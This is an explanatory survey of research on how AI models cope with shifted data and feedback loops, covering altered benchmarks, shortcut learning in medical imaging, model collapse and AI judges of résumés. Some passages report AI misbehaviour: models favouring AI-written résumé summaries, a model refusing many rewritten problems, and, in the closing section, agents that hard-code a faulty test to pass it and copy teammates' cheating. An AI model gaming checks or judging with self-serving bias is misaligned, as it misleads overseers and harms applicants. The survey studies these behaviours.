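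In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and someone picks three of them at random as presenters. The task is to find the probability that those three sit side by side. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of those ways give three neighbours, so the probability is 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present first and third in either order, so 20 orders meet the condition and the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 10 of 20 attempts. In 3 of the 10 wrong attempts, it noted that the three people must sit together, went back to the original method and answered 1/12.

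The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the 18 models solved.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Simple changes made little difference to the two top-scoring reasoning models. Every model did much worse after the hard changes, but those versions are also harder to solve, so the size of the drop doesn't show how often models fell back on the old method. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorized methods or assumptions. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they are better evidence about cue use than the scores.

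Huang's group also gave the models the original problem and its solution as an example. This helped with some hard versions but misled the models on others, so the net gain for most models was less than five points. A worked example from the old environment can mislead a model when the new case only resembles it.

### Medical questions without the expected answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions from a medical benchmark with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer for 68 questions. The clinical facts stayed the same, so they argued that a model reasoning about the case should do equally well. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama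 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%.

The argument is incomplete because the two versions also differ in how much knowledge they require. A test taker can choose a listed diagnosis by judging it more likely than the others, but has to be fairly sure that every listed diagnosis is wrong before choosing "none". A doctor with an incomplete grasp of the case might therefore lose marks on the altered questions too. Bedi and colleagues did not give those questions to doctors, so their results can't be used to separate reliance on familiar answers from the extra difficulty.

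*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* uses a set of medical questions, *mARC-QA*, to test whether models can depart from a familiar line of thought. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models scored about 50%. The questions are evidently hard for people too, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models did worse.

### Altered problems that are easier for people

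Experiments with riddles can avoid the problem of difficulty, because removing the trick from a riddle should make it easier. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides away on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides away on Monday, which is possible simply because Monday is three days after Friday.

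Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The drop was significant for all nine and smallest for Gemini. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the real ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

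The researchers also tested for memorization by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

A common explanation of score drops is that the original questions were in the training data. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites tests with fresh questions as evidence that memorization caused part of the drop in mathematics. If memorization only inflated the original scores, the altered scores would show a model's true ability. With the riddles, however, memorization apparently lowered the altered scores too, because the familiar wording prompted the old answer.

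The models may only have been following a sensible default, since someone who asks "How is this possible?" usually does want a trick answer, and most riddle-like questions on the internet are real riddles. This explanation is compatible with reliance on surface cues, because a model following this default still judges by the wording. The default is ecologically rational where nearly all such questions are riddles, but not where many are ordinary questions. The human participants' results show that it is possible to do better on the altered questions, although their literal approach hurt their performance on the real riddles.

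Extended reasoning, which the models in this study did not use, might have prevented some of their errors. Other 2026 tests suggest that the strongest models cope well with many alterations. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode them. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the rewritten problems, which is a failure but not evidence that it relied on the wrong cues. Models with downloadable weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

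Golikov and colleagues also found that these downloadable models became less accurate when they solved several ordinary problems in a row. A long or cluttered input can therefore lower a score without containing any misleading cue. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) altered partial solutions instead of the problems. Missing or extra steps changed the accuracy of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by at most one point.

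An average can still hide individual problems on which a model is fragile. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) looks at problems that a model always solves in their original form. It labels a problem "robust" if no type of rewrite lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and "spurious" if any type lowers it by at least 25. Because the label depends on the worst result among seven types, it is sensitive to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on every type, the problem should count as robust. But with ten attempts per type, there is about a 40% chance that at least one type will have seven or fewer correct answers, and the problem would then be labeled spurious.

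### From altered problems to everyday use

Experimenters often remove help that a model would have when deployed. Huang's group did not let models run code, because a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility. A deployed model can often run such a program, look up facts or ask the user what a strange clause means.

In practice, models can also fail in ways that altered questions don't test. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports on a study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, in which models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had full information about a patient. But more than 80% of the time they failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses, which a doctor needs while the information is still incomplete.

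Above all, an experiment doesn't measure how often the familiar surface misleads in practice. If a share p of cases are like the altered riddles and the rest are like the real ones, the average accuracy of the nine models would be

84.9(1 − p) + 50.7p.

This is 84.6% if one case in 100 is altered, so hardly anyone would notice the weakness, but it falls to 67.8% if half are altered. Tests on data from new times, places and populations can estimate how often such cases arise naturally. But the model itself can also cause p to rise, if people who would gain from its mistakes learn which wording causes them.

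## Tests of trained models on new times, places and populations

To see how well a model performs under changes that no experimenter designed, researchers usually train it on data from some hospitals, regions or years and test it on data from others. They then compare its score in the new places with its score on new cases from the places it was trained on. The differences between places are exogenous shifts, because hospitals have different patients and equipment whether or not anyone uses the model.

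*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten data sets for such tests. In Camelyon17, a model detects tumour in patches of tissue from breast cancer patients. Accuracy averaged 93.2% at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% at a new hospital. In iWildCam, a model identifies the animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Its score, which penalises both missed animals and false alarms, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 when the photographs came from new cameras.

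Koh and colleagues picked only data sets with large drops in performance and left out real shifts that barely affected it, such as self-driving data from different locations and product reviews from different years. The collection therefore shows that large drops occur, but not how common they are.

A model can also score lower in a new place because the task is harder there. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for instance, which makes individual heads harder to count. If a model finds 90% of heads in familiar fields and 70% in new ones, while a model trained partly on the new fields finds 75% there, the shift accounts for only 5 points of the drop and the harder fields account for the other 15. In the real wheat data, a model trained on some of the new fields scored 63.3% there, against 49.6% for one that was not, so the shift did lower the score. The Camelyon17 figures above lack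 this control.

### A hospital mark that stood in for pneumonia

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that works in the training data but has no lasting connection to the answer. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a clear case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so anyone who knew where an X-ray came from could guess the diagnosis quite well without looking at the lungs.

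The researchers measured success by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would put 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of such pairs in the right order. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so they tie and count as half. The total is about 0.86, and the researchers got 0.861 when they ranked their test set by hospital alone.

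A neural network trained to find pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Networks could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

The AUC of 0.931 was misleading, and the network did not read Indiana's X-rays especially badly. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. When all the X-rays come from one hospital system, the hospital mark cannot separate any pair, so the network has to rely on the rest of the image.

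To check that the network used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the other's rate, the network scored higher at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

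### Whether the better model stays better

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that the models most accurate on data like their training data were usually also the most accurate on data from other settings. One test used satellite photographs, with training pictures from 2002 to 2013 and test pictures from 2016 to 2018. On suitably rescaled axes, a straight line relating accuracy on the earlier pictures to accuracy on the later ones explained 98% of the variation between models. More training data changed both accuracies but kept models on such lines.

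Models in these tests often lost a good deal of accuracy in the new setting, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. This suggests that harmful shortcuts are rare, because a shortcut would raise a model's accuracy in the familiar setting and lower it in the new one, changing its rank. Camelyon17 was an exception. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one.

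An overall line can also hide groups of cases where the models' ranking reverses. Suppose model A is 80% accurate at home and model B is 90% accurate. At a new hospital, A is 72% accurate and B is 70% accurate for one group, which makes up three quarters of the patients. For the remaining patients, A is 60% accurate and B is 90% accurate. B is therefore more accurate overall, by 75% to 69%, but less accurate for the group that includes most patients.

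Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Models that were more accurate on the original collections tended to be more accurate on the new one, with a correlation of 0.86. But an algorithm that searched for X-rays on which better models did worse found 55,000 out of 71,433, and on those the correlation was −0.60. For example, models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs.

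An algorithm that searches for reversals will find some by chance, so the researchers confirmed the result on models they had not used in the search. Wrong labels might also cause reversals, because a model that classifies a mislabelled X-ray correctly is marked wrong. This explanation is less likely because the X-rays that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation in either direction. The share of test images in the reversed group varied widely, and was only 6% in a set of drawings and photographs of objects.

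In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations support only the weaker claim that better models tended to do worse on those cases.

### Models that differ only after the shift

Models trained the same way can behave differently in a new place. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but rely on different features.

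The earlier example of a model with two weights shows how this happens. If two cues always have the same value in training, any two weights that add up to 10 fit equally well. Suppose the cues are a shadow on the lung and a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A model with weights of 10 and 0 and a model with weights of 5 and 5 make the same predictions at that hospital, so no test there could distinguish them. At a new hospital that doesn't print the mark, the first model still predicts 10 for a patient with the shadow, but the second predicts 5.

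D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed for the last stage of training. The models' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The smaller number of photographs from that camera doesn't easily explain the difference. The risks that two of the models stated matched the observed frequencies about equally well on every familiar type of camera, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one.

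The hospital mark improved the pneumonia network's score at the training hospitals, so training for the best score there would tend to produce a network that used the mark. The ten retina models, by contrast, did about equally well on the usual test, so a developer with some photographs from the new camera could pick the best model for it without losing accuracy on the old ones.

Removing a shortcut is harder when few examples reveal it. Koh and colleagues tested three training methods designed to cope with shifts and found that overall they did no better than ordinary training. The main exception was spotting toxic comments, where the best method raised accuracy for the worst-served demographic group from 56% to 70%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that models corrected for shortcuts did much worse on the final test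 than on the data used to choose their settings, which sometimes included only two examples of a rare group. A coin toss would get both right a quarter of the time, so if a developer tries ten settings that do no better than that, there is a 94% chance that at least one will look perfect.

### More data and the marks that hospitals leave

Developers now train pathology foundation models on huge collections of tissue slides and then adapt them to particular tasks. This broad training does not reliably remove shortcuts based on which hospital a slide came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models and found that all strongly encoded the hospital. The hospital was easier to predict from a model's internal representation of a slide than the type of cancer was. When classifiers built on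 these models got the cancer type wrong, the mistakes could be traced to slides of other cancers from the same hospital.

More training data seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which robustness correlated with the amount of training data (0.69). None of the models was fully robust, though, and accuracy still dropped between hospitals after the researchers corrected the slides' colours and the models' representations of the slides. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models in nearly the same order on three different benchmarks. A hospital could therefore reduce the risk, though not eliminate it, by choosing a robust model.

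Some recent systems lose little accuracy at new hospitals. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports on a Thai model for chest X-rays, trained on 874,858 images from one hospital. Its average AUC was 0.994 there and 0.970 across 13 hospitals. This means that when the model compared an X-ray that showed a given finding with one that didn't, the share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3%. A doctor would probably still find the ranking very useful. Training at one hospital may have helped in one respect, because it kept the model from learning to use differences between hospitals, the way Zech's network did.

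### Laws, software and medical advice that change after training

A language model's training data end at a cutoff date, but the cutoff is not always sharp. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that single models can have several partial cutoffs and that developers' stated dates were sometimes off by months or years.

Models do not necessarily reason worse about material from after their training cutoffs. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate on papers from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. But when the researchers blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection, models usually did somewhat worse on the later papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 45.1% to 41.5% on one set. The likely reason is that filling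 in a blank depends partly on having seen the text, while working out a theorem takes the same reasoning whenever the paper was published.

When a law changes, the right answer to the same question may change too, which is a concept shift. On January 1, 2025, for instance, Germany began to let tenants object to an eviction notice by email instead of requiring a signed letter. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about such amendments and gave them to two models with earlier knowledge cutoffs. The table shows how often the models reached the correct legal conclusion.

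| Model | No sources | Web search | Statutes supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |

Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half of those right. One would expect scores below that from a model that confidently applies the old law. Claude's score was also low partly because it declined to answer 22 questions. Every question concerned an amended rule, so the results don't show how often the models would be wrong about German law in general.

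The method that worked best took the date from the question and gave the model only the versions of the law in force at that time. Web search was less reliable, partly because it tends to find the current law even for old cases. On questions about events before an amendment, the newer ChatGPT-5.2 answered 47% correctly with web search and 73% with the statutes selected by date.

Models' medical knowledge seems to fade more gradually. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 changes in clinical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and outdated advice 15% of the time. Accuracy declined steadily for more recent guidelines, perhaps because fewer texts discuss a new guideline than an established one, and did not drop suddenly at the training cutoff. Search tools changed scores by between −3%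 and +14%. They helped less than the supplied statutes did in the German study.

Tests on programming libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, gave similar results. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on functions that had stayed the same across versions of three popular libraries with their scores on functions that had changed. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on the unchanged functions and 86.1 on the changed ones, while the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9. Larger Qwen models did better overall than smaller ones, but all three sizes lost accuracy at about the same rate towards the newest versions. The gap between unchanged and changed functions narrowed across successive GPT models.

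Telling a model which version a project used did not help. A description of the required function added 10 to 20 points, but it also told the model what the programmer wanted, so the gain may not have come from correcting outdated knowledge. The models had no tools in this test, whereas a coding agent can read the documentation and run its code. Cipollone and colleagues did not test agents, but they argue plausibly that an agent looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and that code written with the wrong function often runs without an error.

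### What broad training can and cannot cover

One reading of this evidence is that a broadly trained model has already seen something similar to most new conditions. A new hospital usually resembles at least one hospital in a large data set. Models that are more accurate in the original setting are usually more accurate in the new one too, and the results for the Thai system and the mathematics questions show that accuracy can hold up well. The drops in *WILDS* came from much smaller models and from data sets chosen because they produced such drops.

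On the opposing reading, good averages come mostly from cases that resemble the training data and hide failures on the rest. The results on the reversed groups of X-rays and the amended German laws support this reading. A newer model can be trained on the 2025 amendments, but not on laws that parliament has yet to pass, so retraining only postpones the problem.

The right reading depends largely on the kind of shift. Broad training protects a model well when the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same, provided the training data include enough cases like the new ones. It can't teach a model a relation between inputs and answers that arose after the training cutoff. The model needs current information for that, and the German study suggests that it can use such information well if someone supplies the right version.

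Even an excellent score on data from a new place is little evidence of how a model will perform under endogenous shift, where using the model changes the data it later receives. The slides in Camelyon17, for example, are the same whichever model researchers test on them.

Suppose a firm tests its applicant-screening program on old applications from another city and finds that a college certificate predicts good work there too. Those applicants applied before the program existed, so the test can't show how many people would buy a certificate once they learned it got them interviews. Tests of web search models have the same weakness, since a model may do well on an archive of old pages, but people can later write new pages to influence its answers. To measure such responses, researchers have to follow models in use, as some have done in hospitals.

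## Experiments in which AI systems learn from or judge AI output

Researchers can also create feedback in experiments. They train models on text that earlier models wrote, have models judge AI-written text, or let AI systems read one another's output. Any resulting shift is endogenous, because AI output is part of the environment that AI systems learn from or judge. Experimenters can isolate causes that are hard to separate in deployed systems, but some of the conditions they choose are rare in practice.

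### Refitting a model to its own output

Language models learn largely from web text, some of which now comes from language models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains on the output of the one before. They call the resulting degradation model collapse and distinguish two stages. In early collapse, models lose the rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies much less.

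The simplest example uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, as the model. Suppose someone fits a curve to 100 real measurements by calculating their average and variance, draws 100 new values from that curve, fits a second curve to those values, and so on. The calculated variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own average. That average lies closer to the sampled values than the true one does, so the variance tends to come out slightly too low. With n values its expected size is (n − 1)/n of the true variance, a familiar bias that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, build into their analysis. For n = 100, the expected variance after t generations is therefore

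0.99<sup>t</sup> × the original variance,

which is about 37% of the original after 100 generations. Most runs lose more than this. A typical run keeps only about 13%, and a few runs that happen to widen pull up the average.

Shumailov and colleagues removed the bias in their proof by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays constant, but in any actual run the variance still eventually shrinks to zero, because random errors multiply from one generation to the next. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that without the correction the spread disappears in roughly n generations, so larger samples delay the collapse.

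Rare cases disappear much sooner. Suppose 1 in 200 of a model's outputs mentions a certain disease. A set of 100 outputs has a 61% chance of omitting it, and a model that only reproduced the frequencies in that set would never mention the disease again. Suresh and colleagues showed that the time before a word disappears from such a model's output is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. A model could therefore keep answering common questions well while its judgment of unusual cases got worse.

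Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a data set of the same size, trained a new copy on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. But when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

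### Keeping the original data

Discarding all earlier data after each round is a strong assumption, since pages people wrote years ago stay on the web after a company trains a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding the earlier data with adding each model's output to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models on children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

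They explained the difference with linear regression. Suppose a model has d cues and T examples per round, and the outcomes have noise of variance σ². If new data replace the old, the expected error after n rounds is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

If the data accumulate, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its original size in the first case. In the second case, it is about 1.63 times its original size and can never exceed π²/6 times, or about 1.64. The batch from round i makes up 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

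Accumulating data also means training on more data, which might have explained the result. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained some models on equally large sets that contained only the latest model's output. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so the older data must have helped. Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in a test with photographs of faces. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

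GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the language test, so the later models were protected by having a fixed starting set, regardless of who wrote it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) similarly concludes that, in groups of models that learn from one another, a model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing, provided the data come from a stable source.

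Turgeman and Tirer proved that if the person in the Gaussian example keeps all the data, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, even if no new real measurements arrive. If a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small, the fitted curve eventually converges to the true one, even if nobody knows which values are real, but this may take a very long time. Halving the expected squared error of the average takes twice as many values when all the data are real, 32 times as many when 90% of the new data are generated, and about 10<sup>15</sup> times as many when 99% are.

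These proofs assume that the real data always come from the same distribution. If the world changes, keeping the old data prevents collapse, but the old and generated data together can nearly hide the change. Suppose a data set has 1,000 old values with an average of 50, and the true average then moves to 56. Adding 1,000 new real values would raise the overall average to 53. If 900 of the new values instead came from a model that had learned the old average, the overall average would rise only to 50.3.

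### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they use the term differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they applied the term to any increase in error. Gerstgrasser's group, which included Schaeffer, saw no collapse in the same graph because the error had not kept growing.

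The Gaussian example also combines two kinds of failure, because the average drifts away from the true value as the variance shrinks. With the corrected variance estimate and 100 values per generation, the average typically drifts by about one original standard deviation over 100 generations. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this drift, not the loss of variety, makes the distance from the original data grow without limit in the proof by Shumailov and colleagues. In the OPT-125m experiment, the error levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. That experiment counts as collapse on some definitions, because later models wrote text that the first would never have produced, but not on the definition that requires the error to keep growing.

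Schaeffer and colleagues then weighed the published results by how closely each study matched the way leading companies train their models. These companies use more data for each new model, filter it better, and keep the old data. Schaeffer's group therefore expects no catastrophic rise in error, but expects models to lose some rare data and cannot say how much. This forecast depends on the group's view of what is realistic, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Still, the two camps agree more than their terms suggest, because Shumailov's group also warned mainly about rare cases, which often concern marginalized groups.

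### Filtering what the model writes

Before training on model output, developers usually have a person, a program or another model reject the worst of it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this judge a verifier in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, and they studied its effect over many rounds of training. They started with an image generator trained on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own filtered output, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on the full set of 60,000 pictures. Without the filter, its output degraded badly.

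The verifier supplied the extra information, but it also limits how much the model can improve. Yi and colleagues proved for linear regression that the model's estimate ends up matching the verifier's. Suppose the true value is 50, but the verifier's estimate is 52 and it tends to accept answers near that. A model that starts at 45 will improve until it reaches 50, then get worse as it continues to 52. A developer who stopped checking against real data after the first few rounds would see only the improvement.

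A verifier that judges familiar cases correctly can still do damage. A small hospital with little data of its own, for example, might keep only the generated cases that resemble its own patients. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that such selection removes the variety that repeated training needs.

Carefully made synthetic data can be better training material than ordinary web text, at least for one generation. For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the French AI company Pleias and several universities used language models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of questions, reasoning and answers. They trained a small model on this material and compared it with otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational documents from the web. For the same amount of computing, the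 model trained on synthetic data scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

When the researchers prompted a single large model for questions, it produced a narrow range of phrasings. To get more varied data, they trained a separate model to write questions and randomly varied features such as the difficulty and the kind of user. The finished model still did much worse than a comparable open model on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which a limited set of articles can't supply.

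According to *It's All Training*, many recent major models learned partly from synthetic rewordings of real text. Training on AI output is therefore common outside the laboratory, but training only on AI output for many generations, with no filter and no source material, is not. The closest real equivalent may be an organization with little data that repeatedly retrains a model on its own output. Large developers are more likely to collect one another's output from the web unintentionally, a case that *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines.

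### Models that judge AI-written résumés

If a model ends up with its verifier's beliefs, the verifier's preferences matter, and language models increasingly do the judging. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether language models favour their own writing when they screen job applicants. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became widespread and had each of nine models write a new opening summary from the rest of each résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the one it judged stronger, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

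Both summaries described the same person, so neither could show a better candidate. In Brunswik's lens model, a judge that consistently favours one style here is using a cue with no validity for the applicant's ability. But the AI summary might be better written, so the researchers adjusted for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. They also recruited 18 people to judge a sample of the pairs without knowing who or what had written each summary.

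The study measures self-preference as the rate at which a model picks its own summary minus the rate at which it picks the human one. A self-preference of 82% means the model picks its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. After adjusting for quality, self-preference was 67% to 82% in the five largest models. Among the smaller models, it was 28% for Mistral-7B and 12% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the smallest model had none. Three of the large models consistently chose their own summaries even where the human judges preferred the original.

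Adjusting for length and tone misses much of what makes a summary good, so some of the remaining gap may reflect better writing. The human judgments are better evidence on this point, but each comparison had only three people judging 30 pairs each.

It is also unclear how much of this is a preference for a model's *own* writing. Results were weak and mixed when models compared their own summaries with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12% after the adjustment for quality, and over Llama 3.3 70B's by 15.5%. GPT-4o, which had the strongest bias against human text, preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when the researchers used the human judgments to control for quality. The models may mostly favour AI writing in general. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between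 products, academic papers and films, and found that the models tended to choose the options that a language model had described.

If AI judges favour AI writing in general, any popular writing tool will help applicants, but if each judge favours only its own writing, applicants gain by guessing which model the employer uses.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, and each candidate had two résumés, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the judging model. The model picked four of the ten résumés. Without bias, it would pick two of each kind on average. The researchers report that applicants who used the judging model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields like sales and accounting.

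These percentages are ambiguous because elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for a difference between two rates. If 60% is a relative increase, the judge shortlisted about 49% of the AI versions and 31% of the human ones. If it is a difference in percentage points, the figures are 70% and 10%. Either way, the AI versions have a large advantage, given that the applicants' qualifications are the same.

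Xu and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the other, two small models with little or no self-preference voted alongside the large one. The table shows self-preference over human text, adjusted for quality.

| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
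| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction cut the bias by 17% to 62% and the panel by 60% to 71%, although the paper's introduction gives the overall range as 17% to 63%. The panel's success may be less impressive than it looks. Suppose the two small models merely tossed coins. At least one of them would agree with GPT-4o three times out of four, so the panel would pick GPT-4o's summary

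0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25,

or 70.5% of the time. Self-preference would fall from 82% to 41%, even though coin tosses contain no information about the applicants. To show that the panel judges better, and not just more randomly, the researchers would also need to test how often it picks the stronger candidate.

Applicants already use language models to write résumés, and employers already use them to screen applications. But an employer's system would normally see the whole résumé and the job description, which would probably reduce the summary's influence, and a person may make the final choice. Many applicants also ask a model only to polish their own text. When Xu and colleagues tested this, most judges still favoured the polished version, though generally by less. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. The bias was stronger in larger models, which is some reason to expect it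 in newer ones, but developers could have trained it away.

The study had no repeated rounds, so it doesn't show how applicants would respond. Xu's group worries that the favoured style could become entrenched. The harm to people who write their own résumés would be greatest while AI writing was spreading. If everyone eventually used the same tool, the judge could no longer tell applicants apart by that style.

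### Agents that copy one another's cheating

AI output can also change a model's behaviour without retraining, because the model reads it while working. This is common among AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, often in teams that share files. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on whether they learn to cheat from one another.

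Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited getting around the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by reporting the faulty test or submitting a correct program that failed it, or it might cheat by writing a program that detected the test and returned the wrong answer. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it.

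When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of the previous round's programs. Software labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest programs.

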